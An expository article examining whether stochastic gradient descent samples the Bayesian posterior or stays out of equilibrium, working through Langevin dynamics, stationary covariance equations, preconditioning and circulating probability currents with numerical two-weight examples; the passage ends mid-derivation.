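# Does stochastic gradient descent sample the Bayesian posterior, or does training stay out of equilibrium?

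## What would it mean for SGD to sample the posterior?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is a search for weights that make the outputs fit a set of examples. The search starts from randomly drawn weights, and each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different networks.

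One account of how often training ends in one network rather than another comes from Bayesian statistics, which puts a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and updates it using the data. The updated distribution is the posterior, and on this view SGD draws networks from something close to it. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proposed a version of this idea in which the noise from small batches drives the weights towards minima that are broad as well as deep, as a Bayesian would want. Physicists have tended to be more doubtful. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe training as a driven process that often stays out of equilibrium even after the loss has levelled off. The disagreement is partly factual and partly about wording, because "SGD samples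 the posterior" can mean at least five things.

### From the loss to the posterior

Write $\theta$ for the weights and suppose there are $N$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$. Let the loss on one example be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct target, and let $L(\theta)$ be the mean of this over all $N$ examples. One step of SGD is

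$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla L_B(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_B$ is the mean loss on a fresh random batch of $B$ examples. On average the batch gradient equals the full gradient $\nabla L$. The difference between them is the mini-batch noise, and when $B$ is much smaller than $N$ its covariance is roughly $C(\theta)/B$, where $C(\theta)$ measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. This noise changes as the weights move, and it is usually much stronger in some directions than in others.

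No posterior appears in that update. It comes in when one reads the loss as a likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed targets given the weights. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by a prior $p(\theta)$, the distribution over weights before any data, and a product of probabilities is the exponential of a sum of logarithms:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta) \;=\; p(\theta)\, e^{-N L(\theta)}.$$

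If the prior is flat over the region of interest, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/T}$ with $T = 1/N$. In physics, this is the Gibbs (or Boltzmann) distribution for a system with energy $L$ at temperature $T$. The temperature is very low. With 50,000 examples, raising the mean loss by 0.001 cuts the posterior density by a factor of $e^{50}$. But a region of slightly worse weights can still hold more total probability than a better region if it is vastly larger.

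A flat prior is convenient, but a Gaussian prior is more common. With a Gaussian prior, Smith and Le write the posterior as exp(−C), where C is the summed loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Practitioners call this penalty weight decay.

### A process built to sample it

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with uniform Gaussian noise of constant strength. In continuous time,

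$$d\theta = -\nabla V(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

where $V$ is the function to descend and $dW$ is a small random kick, equally strong in every direction and at every $\theta$. To see where the process settles, picture a cloud of many copies and follow its density $p$. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive the equation for the density, the Fokker-Planck equation. In the notation used here it is

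$$\partial_t p = -\nabla\cdot J, \qquad J = -p\,\nabla V - T\,\nabla p.$$

$J$ is the probability current. Its first term is the drift downhill on $V$, and its second is diffusion from regions of high probability density to regions of low density. The two terms cancel everywhere if $\nabla \log p = -\nabla V/T$, which gives the Gibbs distribution, $p \propto e^{-V/T}$. This argument assumes that $T$ is constant. If the noise varied with position or direction, the current would generally not vanish at that density.

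If $V = L$ and $T = 1/N$, the Langevin process has the flat-prior posterior as its stationary distribution, the one that further running leaves unchanged. Helias and colleagues show that adding a weight-decay term $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to $V$ supplies a Gaussian prior of variance $T/\gamma$. They use the summed squared error, for which the temperature also sets how much noise the posterior assumes in the targets, so almost any temperature gives an exact posterior under some assumption about the data. When the loss is already a negative log-likelihood, any temperature other than $1/N$ gives a tempered posterior, which is broader or narrower than the real one.

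Computers take finite steps, and full gradients are expensive. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, therefore uses the SGD step and adds Gaussian noise by hand:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The added noise has variance $2T\eta$ per step, while the mini-batch noise contributes about $\eta^2 C/B$. As $\eta$ shrinks, the mini-batch noise fades faster, so the added noise dominates. Theorists often drop mini-batches altogether. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses full gradients plus Gaussian noise under the same name, and obtains the posterior as the stationary distribution in the limit $\eta \to 0$.

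Deleting the last term gives plain SGD. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) treats the source of the noise as the only difference between the discretised Langevin process and SGD, but that difference is large. Huang and Deng point out that mini-batch noise would lead to a Gibbs distribution if it were isotropic and constant, but that real mini-batch noise is neither.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls SGD "formally a Gibbs sampler", assuming small batches and a gradient covariance that varies slowly with the weights. Slow variation is not enough, because even a constant covariance can be a thousand times larger along one direction than another, and then the Gibbs form does not follow.

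### Stationary is weaker than equilibrium

A distribution is stationary if as much probability flows into each region as flows out. Equilibrium also requires detailed balance, which means that every transition is as frequent as its reverse, so the current $J$ is zero everywhere. Steady traffic on a roundabout is stationary because the number of cars on each stretch stays the same, but it is not in equilibrium because all the cars go the same way round.

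The distinction disappears with a single weight. A steady current along a line would have to come in from infinity and go out to infinity, which is impossible if the weight stays in a bounded range. With two or more weights, the current can circulate. Huang and Deng call a stationary distribution in which $J$ is not zero a nonequilibrium steady state.

A process can be out of equilibrium and still have the same stationary distribution as one in equilibrium. For example, two weights in a round bowl, $V = \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, with Langevin noise at temperature $T$, have a round Gaussian as their stationary distribution. Adding a force perpendicular to the line from the centre, and proportional to the distance from the centre, makes the distribution rotate, but its density doesn't change because it is round. The process now violates detailed balance at every point except the centre. Finding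 circulating currents in SGD would therefore rule out equilibrium, but would not by itself rule out the posterior.

### Five claims

The statement that SGD samples the posterior can mean any of the following.

1. Training reaches a stationary distribution over weights.
2. That stationary distribution is an equilibrium.
3. It is the posterior over weights.
4. It is the posterior over functions, once one lumps together all the weights that compute the same function.
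5. Many separate runs, each from fresh random weights and each stopped early, end in networks that are distributed like the posterior.

These conditions can't be ranked so that each implies the one before it. A process can be in equilibrium at ten times the right temperature, in which case it samples a tempered posterior rather than the posterior itself. The rotating cloud has the right distribution over weights but is not in equilibrium. The right distribution over weights guarantees the right distribution over functions, but the reverse is false. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, so a training method could always favour one of these versions and still give every function its correct probability.

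The Langevin result describes the limit of infinite time, so it doesn't show that a finite run reaches the stationary distribution. *From Global to Local* (2025) surveys the convergence guarantees for SGLD and related algorithms and finds that their conditions are often incompatible with the loss surfaces of neural networks, which have many degenerate minima, where some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Even algorithms designed to sample the posterior therefore have no general guarantee of doing so for neural networks.

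The order in which time goes to infinity and temperature goes to zero also matters. Noiseless gradient descent stays in the minimum downhill of its start, however long it runs. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that running Langevin dynamics forever at a fixed temperature, and only then lowering the temperature, need not give the same result. At any temperature above zero, the process can in principle cross every barrier. This makes it ergodic, meaning that one long run visits states with the frequencies of the stationary distribution, wherever it began. Helias and colleagues mention two ways to collect an ensemble of networks: training from several starting points, or sampling one run at different times after it has reached equilibrium. The two agree only if the run has lasted long enough for its starting point not to matter. Physicists have two ways to test for this, discussed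 later: aging, in which a system's dynamics slow down the longer it has run, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, an equilibrium law linking how a system responds to a push with how it fluctuates on its own.

### Posterior samples without equilibrium

The claim about many early-stopped runs differs from the others because it concerns a population of runs and doesn't depend on what any one of them would do if it continued. A population of runs can match the posterior exactly even when training has no noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) describes one such case, which it credits to Matthews and colleagues. In linear regression with noiseless data and more weights than examples, drawing the initial weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence gives an exact posterior sample.

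We can see why in a model with two weights and output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Suppose the only training example has input $(1,1)$ and target 2. The weights that fit it form the line $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$. The gradient is always perpendicular to this line, so gradient descent moves each starting point to the line without changing its position along it. If the starting points are drawn from the prior, an isotropic Gaussian centred on zero, the end points form a Gaussian along the line, centred on $(1,1)$ and with the same standard deviation. The Bayesian posterior for noiseless data is the prior restricted to the line, which is the same Gaussian.

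Training has not equilibrated in this example. Every point on the line is a resting point, so any distribution along it would be stationary, and the end points follow the posterior only because of how the starting weights were chosen. If the starting weights came from a narrower Gaussian, the end points would be too narrowly spread and further training would not widen them, while extending a single run would still yield only one network.

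Sampling the posterior requires an extra step when the targets are noisy. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that, for Bayesian linear regression, training on randomly perturbed copies of the data with a random regularisation term can generate exact posterior samples. The proof depends on the model being linear. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), separately trained standard neural networks are different peaks of the posterior rather than samples from it.

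The argument is looser for deep networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) define a function by the labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs. Their likelihood is 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other, so their posterior is the distribution of functions they would get by repeatedly drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. They compare this posterior with how often each function appears when they train between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment, typically stopping each network after the first epoch with zero training error. Further training would keep changing the weights, so these networks are not samples from any stationary distribution.

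The posterior probability of a function measures the volume of weights that compute it, and the training frequency measures its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Mingard and colleagues argue that if volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, basin sizes should broadly follow them. They compare this with the finding that the RNA structures an evolving population reaches first are roughly those that random sequences produce most often. Neither argument relies on steady states, and they warn that analogies with Langevin dynamics may rest on assumptions that hold only on prohibitively long time-scales. The basin argument is a heuristic and can support only rough agreement between the two frequencies. A thousandfold distortion from training hardly matters if one function has $10^{50}$ times the volume of another, but it can change which function training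 finds more often if the ratio is only ten.

Conversely, a training process could have the exact posterior as its stationary distribution but still be far from it at the end of every run of practical length.

### What depends on the answer

Bayesian theories of why trained networks do well on new data describe the posterior, so they apply to trained networks only to the extent that one of the five claims holds. Göring and colleagues test their account of how networks learn features on networks trained with SGLD, which is designed to sample the posterior, so a further step is needed to apply such results to SGD. For Mingard and colleagues, if training frequencies follow the posterior, good generalisation comes mostly from the network's architecture, which fixes how much volume each function has, and owes little to SGD.

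The gap is widest for singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weights give the same function. It predicts how the posterior balances accuracy against degeneracy, measured by the local learning coefficient, and how that balance shifts as the number of examples grows. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan interviewed Murfet, one of the theory's leading researchers. Murfet said that connecting the theory's results on generalisation to deep learning would require the end points of SGD runs to resemble the posterior, at least closely enough that test error averaged over runs is similar to the Bayesian average. This condition is close to the claim about many runs, and it does not require equilibrium. He added that nobody had established the connection, that he did not know whether it was true, and that he did not expect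 the question to be settled soon.

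## When is SGD's stationary distribution the posterior?

Mini-batch noise isn't uniform, so there is no general reason to expect plain SGD to settle into the posterior. Near a single minimum, though, we can calculate the distribution it does settle into. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) does this for SGD with a constant learning rate, extending an earlier version of the result in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016). Later work often cites the 2017 paper for the claim that SGD approximately samples the posterior. Its equations give the posterior for one kind of noise, but they give a distribution of the wrong shape for the noise that a well-fitting model produces.

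### The covariance equation

With a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards a minimum and then keeps fluctuating around it. We put the minimum at $\theta = 0$ and write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the fluctuating weights. Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions.

1. The mini-batch noise is Gaussian. A batch gradient averages $B$ randomly drawn examples, so the central limit theorem makes this plausible unless $B$ is very small.
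2. The noise covariance $C/B$ is the same throughout the cloud.
3. The steps are small enough for a continuous-time process to stand in for the discrete one.
4. The loss is quadratic, $L(\theta) = \tfrac12\theta^\top A\,\theta$. Here $A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the loss curves upwards in every direction.

The fourth assumption also keeps the weights in one basin. Mandt and colleagues defend this by noting that the time a noisy process takes to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier.

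They derive the covariance in continuous time, but the update rule leads to the same place. For a quadratic loss the full gradient is $A\theta$, so one step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = (I - \eta A)\,\theta_k - \eta\,\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is the mini-batch noise. Fresh noise is independent of the current position, so the two contributions to the covariance add:

$$\Sigma_{k+1} = (I-\eta A)\,\Sigma_k\,(I-\eta A) + \frac{\eta^2}{B}\,C.$$

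In the stationary state $\Sigma_{k+1} = \Sigma_k$. Multiplying out and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A - \eta A\Sigma A = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

If $\eta$ is small compared with one over the largest curvature, the third term is negligible, which leaves the equation of Mandt and colleagues:

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

The left side is the rate at which the slope of the loss pulls the cloud in, and the right side is the rate at which noise spreads it out. For a single weight with curvature $\lambda$ and noise variance $c$, the solution is $\Sigma = \eta c/(2B\lambda)$. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, only multiplies the right side by a constant, so it changes the size of the cloud but not its shape.

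The posterior in the same basin is proportional to $e^{-NL}$, a Gaussian with covariance $A^{-1}/N$. Substituting that for $\Sigma$ turns the left side into $2I/N$. SGD therefore has the posterior as its stationary distribution exactly when

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,C = \frac{2}{N}\,I.$$

No learning rate can satisfy this unless $C$ is already a multiple of the identity matrix.

### Uniform noise and noise that follows the curvature

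Suppose first that the noise is uniform, $C = cI$, so that SGD is Langevin dynamics with the noise coming from the batches. Then $\Sigma = \frac{\eta c}{2B}A^{-1}$, which is proportional to the posterior covariance. The two are equal when the learning rate is $\eta = 2B/(Nc)$, and a different rate gives a tempered posterior.

A good statistical model has a different $C$. The reason is an identity about probabilities, which *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) uses to relate SGD noise to the Hessian. For any input, the probabilities that a model gives to all possible targets add up to 1, whatever the weights. Differentiating that sum twice with respect to the weights must give zero:

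$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_k \ln p\;\partial_l \ln p\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\partial_k\partial_l \ln p\big] = 0.$$

The loss on one example is $-\ln p$, so the average product of two gradient components equals the average second derivative of the loss when the targets are drawn from the model itself. If the real data resemble such draws, the equality holds approximately for averages over the data too. At the minimum the mean gradient is zero, so the average product of gradients is the gradient covariance $C$. The average second derivative is the Hessian $A$, so $C \approx A$.

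Mandt and colleagues adopt $C = A$ as a fifth assumption later in their paper, where they note that it makes SGD's distribution isotropic:

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,I.$$

Along a steep direction, the loss pulls the weights back harder, but SGD's noise is also larger. The two effects cancel, so the variance of the weights doesn't depend on how steep the direction is. By contrast, the posterior's variance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is $1/(N\lambda)$, so it is narrow where the loss is steep.

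For two weights with $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, $N = 1000$, $B = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, SGD has variance $0.001/20 = 0.00005$ in both directions. The posterior variance is 0.001 along the shallow direction and 0.00001 along the steep one. SGD's variance is therefore 20 times too small in the shallow direction and 5 times too large in the steep one.

Retuning the learning rate doesn't help much, because matching the posterior requires $\eta = 0.02$ in the shallow direction and $\eta = 0.0002$ in the steep one. Mandt and colleagues derive the best compromise by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical. Their optimal rate is $\eta^* = 2BD/(N\,\mathrm{tr}\,C)$, where $D$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{tr}\,C$ is the sum of the noise variances. Here it is about 0.0004, which makes SGD's distribution twice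 as wide as the posterior in the steep direction and 50 times too narrow in the shallow one.

SGLD approximates the posterior better at the original learning rate, because its added noise is equal in every direction. Including this noise in the derivation above gives $A\Sigma + \Sigma A = \frac{2}{N}I + \frac{\eta}{B}C$. The second term on the right is the error from minibatch sampling.

| Method | Variance, curvature 1 | Variance, curvature 100 |
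|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| SGD, $\eta = 0.001$ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| SGD, best single rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| SGLD, $\eta = 0.001$ | 0.00105 | 0.00006 |
| Preconditioned SGD (below) | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

### An equilibrium that is not the posterior

No probability circulates in this example, because each weight moves independently along its own line. More generally, if $C = A$, the drift contributes $-pA\theta$ to the probability current and the diffusion contributes $-\frac{\eta}{2B}A\nabla p$, which for the round Gaussian equals $+pA\theta$. The two cancel everywhere, so the process has detailed balance. SGD here is in equilibrium, but in that of a round bowl rather than the actual loss, and a test for detailed balance alone would not detect the difference. Currents appear when the noise and the curvature have different principal axes, which the next section covers.

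SGD's stationary distribution is not a tempered posterior either. Tempering multiplies every variance by the same factor, so a tempered posterior would keep the 100-to-1 ratio between the two directions, while SGD's ratio is 1 to 1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* cites Mandt and colleagues for the claim that a tempered posterior can often approximate constant-rate SGD, but Mandt and colleagues' analysis supports this only for nearly uniform noise. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) also arrive at a tempered posterior in *Almost Bayesian*, but they use a different argument that relies on degenerate minima, which a quadratic bowl doesn't have.

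The online course notes *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* set $C \approx A$, derive the round distribution, which has equal variance in every direction, and mistakenly conclude that SGD matches the posterior at $\eta = 2B/N$. They check this by fitting a mean and a standard deviation to 200 draws from a normal distribution, and the two distributions look close when plotted. But the curvatures in that model are about 1 and 2, so the round distribution gets one variance right and the other wrong by a factor of about two, which is hard to see on a plot. With curvatures of 1 and 100, the second variance would be wrong by a factor of 100, and the plot would clearly show the mismatch.

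### Repairing the shape

The cure is to give each direction its own learning rate. Preconditioned SGD multiplies the batch gradient by a matrix $H$ in place of the single number $\eta$, and the covariance equation becomes

$$HA\Sigma + \Sigma AH = \frac{1}{B}\,HCH.$$

Substituting the posterior covariance $A^{-1}/N$ reduces the left side to $2H/N$, so the equation holds if $H = \frac{2B}{N}C^{-1}$. Mandt and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the KL divergence and, under their four assumptions, brings it to zero. In the example, $H = \mathrm{diag}(0.02, 0.0002)$, whose diagonal entries are the two rates that a single $\eta$ could not both supply.

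They tested this on linear regression with 4,898 wine ratings and 45,730 protein records, and on logistic regression with 245,057 records of skin colour. The measured covariance of the SGD iterates agreed well with the covariance equation. Agreement with the posterior was much worse for plain SGD, as the theory predicted. At the best single learning rate, the KL divergence was 18.7 for wine, 1000.9 for protein and 0.471 for skin, while full preconditioning reduced it to 0.7, 1.8 and 0.005.

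The authors concluded that the preconditioner matters more than artificial noise, but their SGLD results complicate this. SGLD had artificial noise and no preconditioner, yet it scored 2.9 on wine and 4.5 on protein, far closer to the posterior than plain SGD. Uniform noise also seems to correct much of the distribution's shape, as the table above suggests.

A full preconditioner is impractical for a large network, because a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. A diagonal one would need only a million, but it corrects the distribution's shape only along the coordinate axes. In the regression tests it scored 14.0, 678.4 and 0.921. The last figure is worse than the result with a single learning rate. In theory this can't happen, because a single rate is a special case of a diagonal matrix, so some assumption or estimate must have been wrong.

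A more basic obstacle is that $C$ is computed from the gradients of $N$ examples, so its rank can't exceed $N$. In a network with more weights than examples, $C$ therefore has no inverse, and some directions get no mini-batch noise. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding weak uniform noise, which is a step towards SGLD.

They also proposed averaging the iterates over one pass through the data, and claimed that under $C = A$ each average would be roughly one posterior sample. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, say this is wrong because the terms the argument ignores are not small over a single pass. Their objection holds in the two-weight example, where a pass takes 100 steps. In the steep direction, SGD's position stops depending on its earlier position after about 10 steps, so the average has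 variance 0.000009, close to the posterior's 0.00001. In the shallow direction this takes about 1000 steps, so averaging over 100 has little effect and the result is still about 20 times too narrow.

### Where the theory is on firm ground

Seo (2026) proves in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* that the stationary distribution is close to the Gaussian predicted by the covariance equation if the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and the noise is bounded and does not depend on the weights. The approximation improves as the step size $\eta$ gets smaller, because the error shrinks like $\eta$ while the distribution's width shrinks only like $\sqrt{\eta}$.

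Negrea and colleagues don't require the loss to be convex. Instead, they let the dataset grow and lower the learning rate as it does. SGD's path then converges to that of the continuous-time process, even if the model is wrong about the data. When the model is wrong, $C$ and $A$ differ, and long-run averages of the iterates have a covariance proportional to $A^{-1}CA^{-1}$. This covariance describes how much the best-fitting weights would vary between fresh datasets, and it differs from the posterior covariance unless $C = A$.

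Neither theorem covers a typical deep network. Its loss isn't convex, and it often has more weights than examples, whereas the large-sample limit assumes a fixed number of weights. As *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes, the loss is also highly degenerate. This violates the fourth assumption.

### Steps that are not small

The proven error bounds for the continuous-time approximation apply to a fixed length of training. *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018) summarises results showing that the error of the standard equation shrinks in proportion to $\eta$, or to $\eta^2$ with a correction term. *Continuous-time Models for Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2018) notes that the constant in such a bound grows exponentially with the length of training unless something like strong convexity prevents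 it. A stationary distribution concerns unlimited time, so the bounds are of little use for studying it outside the convex case.

For a quadratic loss we can see the error exactly. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that the stationary variance of discrete SGD with one weight, in the notation used here, is

$$\frac{\eta c}{B\lambda\,(2-\eta\lambda)}.$$

The continuous-time formula has 2 in place of $2-\eta\lambda$. In the example, $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1 along the steep direction, and the error is about 5%. The true variance is double the prediction at $\eta\lambda = 1$ and infinite at $\eta\lambda = 2$, where each step lands as far past the minimum as it started from it. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the formula for many weights, with the same limit, $\eta < 2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$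 is the largest curvature.

Real training runs near that limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that under full-batch gradient descent the largest curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there. Andreyev and Beneventano's *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that under SGD the curvature of the mini-batch loss along the mini-batch gradient settles at $2/\eta$, while the largest curvature of the full loss stays lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tries to explain this gap. In both cases training adjusts the curvature to the learning rate, so choosing a smaller rate doesn't guarantee that steps become small relative to the curvature.

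Some evidence does support the continuous-time approximation. One can simulate the continuous-time process by shrinking the learning rate and amplifying the noise to compensate. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) did this for Adam, a relative of SGD, on a ResNet-50 image classifier, and the simulation tracked the real run on several measured quantities. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022) credits Li and colleagues with similar evidence for SGD. But *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) notes that the approximation can fail at large step sizes, and *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) points to deviations when $\eta/B$ is large. Agreement during a run also doesn't test the stationary covariance, which depends on long-run behavior along individual directions.

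Shuffling causes a separate problem. Most training goes through the whole dataset in random order before repeating any example, so the noise on successive steps is not independent. *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025) argues that this makes the usual equation inappropriate. If the weights barely move during a pass, the noise over that pass sums to nearly zero. The weights should therefore spread less than the covariance equation predicts along directions in which their position stays correlated over many passes. In the two-weight example, the distribution along the shallow direction, already 20 times too narrow, would be even narrower.

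### Noise that changes with the weights

Different batches have different curvatures as well as different slopes. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, work through a one-weight model of this, in which the batch curvature has mean $\lambda$ and variance $\Gamma$. The noise then grows with distance from the minimum, and the stationary variance becomes

$$\frac{\eta d}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda) - \eta\Gamma},$$

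where $d$ is the variance of the batch gradient at the minimum. If $\Gamma$ is large enough, the denominator reaches zero and the variance grows without limit. The continuous-time version puts the threshold in the wrong place. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$, SGD has a finite variance only if the standard deviation of the curvature stays below 100, but the continuous-time equation allows up to about 141. In between, it predicts a steady state with finite variance that SGD doesn't have.

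The same mechanism can produce heavy tails, meaning that very large excursions are far more common than under a Gaussian. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by a random factor. The factor is usually below 1 in size, but a run of batches with factors above 1 carries the weights far from the minimum. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that heavy tails emerge this way in a continuous-time model of SGD, depending on the step size. Least squares with Gaussian errors has a Gaussian posterior, so a heavy-tailed stationary distribution differs from it in the tails as well as in the covariance. Ignashin and colleagues report that several earlier papers make a different claim, that mini-batch gradients can themselves be heavy-tailed. That would undermine the first assumption directly,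 whereas the random factors can produce heavy tails even if every batch gradient is Gaussian.

### The shape of the cloud in a real network

Ignashin and colleagues also measured the spread of SGD's weights in a small language model with 6.6 million weights. They trained it to a reference point, started 50 independent SGD runs from there, and tracked the variance along the 20 directions of highest curvature at three learning rates. In each direction the variance rose and then levelled off at a value that was roughly independent of curvature and proportional to $\eta$. Noise proportional to curvature would produce this equal spread, whereas a posterior, tempered or not, would have been narrower along directions of higher curvature. As the learning rate rose, the continuous-time formula increasingly underestimated the variance, while the discrete-time formula continued to match it.

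The experiment has limits. The authors fitted the overall strength of the noise at the lowest learning rate, so the experiment tests how the variance scales, not its absolute size. They drew batches with replacement, whereas most training draws them without replacement. They also treat the proportionality between noise and curvature as an observation about these networks, not a general law. Still, the experiment is fairly direct evidence that the favourable case, $C = cI$, does not hold along the steep directions of a trained network.

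That matters for methods that estimate uncertainty from the iterates. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes SWAG, which runs SGD at a constant rate from a trained network, fits a Gaussian to the weights it visits, and uses that Gaussian as an approximate posterior. Where the weights spread equally in all directions, the Gaussian's width reflects the learning rate and batch size, and carries no information about how tightly the data constrain each direction. In the experiments of Ignashin and colleagues, the spread along nearly flat directions was still growing when the runs ended, so it had no settled width.

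## Is the steady state of SGD an equilibrium?

SGD reaches equilibrium when its noise covariance equals the Hessian because the noise and the curvature then have the same principal axes. If their axes differ, probability keeps circulating around the minimum even after the distribution has stopped changing. Experiments on small models have confirmed this circulation in detail. It is limited evidence against SGD sampling the posterior, because a circulating distribution can have nearly the same shape as the posterior, and an equilibrium distribution can favour a different minimum than the posterior does.

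### The current when the noise is uneven

In Langevin dynamics the temperature alone sets the strength of the noise. SGD's uneven, weight-dependent noise needs a matrix instead, $D(\theta) = \eta\, C(\theta)/(2B)$. If each step counts as a time $\eta$, the Fokker-Planck equation becomes

$$\partial_t p = -\nabla\cdot J, \qquad J = -p\,\nabla L - \nabla\cdot(Dp),$$

where component $i$ of the last term is $\sum_j \partial_j (D_{ij}\,p)$. Ohzeki (2026), in *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics*, derives this form by matching the mean and covariance of a single SGD step. Setting $J = 0$ gives the condition for equilibrium:

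$$\nabla \log p = -D^{-1}\big(\nabla L + \nabla\cdot D\big).$$

The left side is a gradient, so the right side must be one too. This always holds with a single weight, but with more weights, multiplying the gradient of the loss by $D^{-1}$ generally produces a field that isn't the gradient of any function, in which case no distribution can make the current vanish.

Even if a solution exists, its density peaks where $\nabla L = -\nabla\cdot D$, which need not be at a minimum of the loss. With one weight, the peak is shifted from the minimum toward the side with weaker noise.

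Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, define a potential $\Phi$ from the stationary distribution, so that $p \propto e^{-\Phi/T}$, where $T$ sets the overall strength of the noise. They prove that $\Phi$ equals the training loss only if the noise is isotropic. To see why, put the Gibbs distribution $p \propto e^{-L/T}$ into the current, with $D$ constant:

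$$J = p\left(\tfrac{1}{T}D - I\right)\nabla L.$$

At the Gibbs distribution, the probability current is zero if $D = TI$. Otherwise a current flows, and in general more probability enters some regions than leaves them, so the Gibbs distribution doesn't last. Noise that varies with the weights allows contrived exceptions. For any constant positive matrix $K$, the anisotropic noise $D = TI + Ke^{L/T}$ makes the current vanish at the Gibbs distribution, but there is no reason to expect mini-batches to produce noise of that form. In the networks that Chaudhari and Soatto examined, the noise covariance had a rank of only about 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights, which is far from isotropic.

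The "variational inference" in their title refers to a second result. During training, the free energy of the weight distribution, defined as the average of $\Phi$ minus $T$ times the entropy, steadily decreases. Up to a constant, this free energy is the KL divergence of the weight distribution from SGD's stationary distribution. The result therefore describes how the weight distribution approaches SGD's stationary distribution, whatever that is, and is no evidence that the stationary distribution is the posterior.

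### Two weights that circulate

Take two weights that follow

$$dx = -Ax\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The noise is equally strong along both axes, but a kick that raises one weight tends to raise the other. The stationary covariance solves $A\Sigma + \Sigma A = 2D$, which here means $2\Sigma_{11} = 2$, $4\Sigma_{22} = 2$ and $3\Sigma_{12} = 1$, so

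$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac13\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Gibbs distribution at temperature 1 has the same two variances but no covariance, so checking only the variance of each weight would not reveal the difference.

For a Gaussian, $\nabla p = -p\,\Sigma^{-1}x$, and the current becomes

$$J = -p\,R\,\Sigma^{-1}x, \qquad R = A\Sigma - D = \begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac16\\ \tfrac16&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

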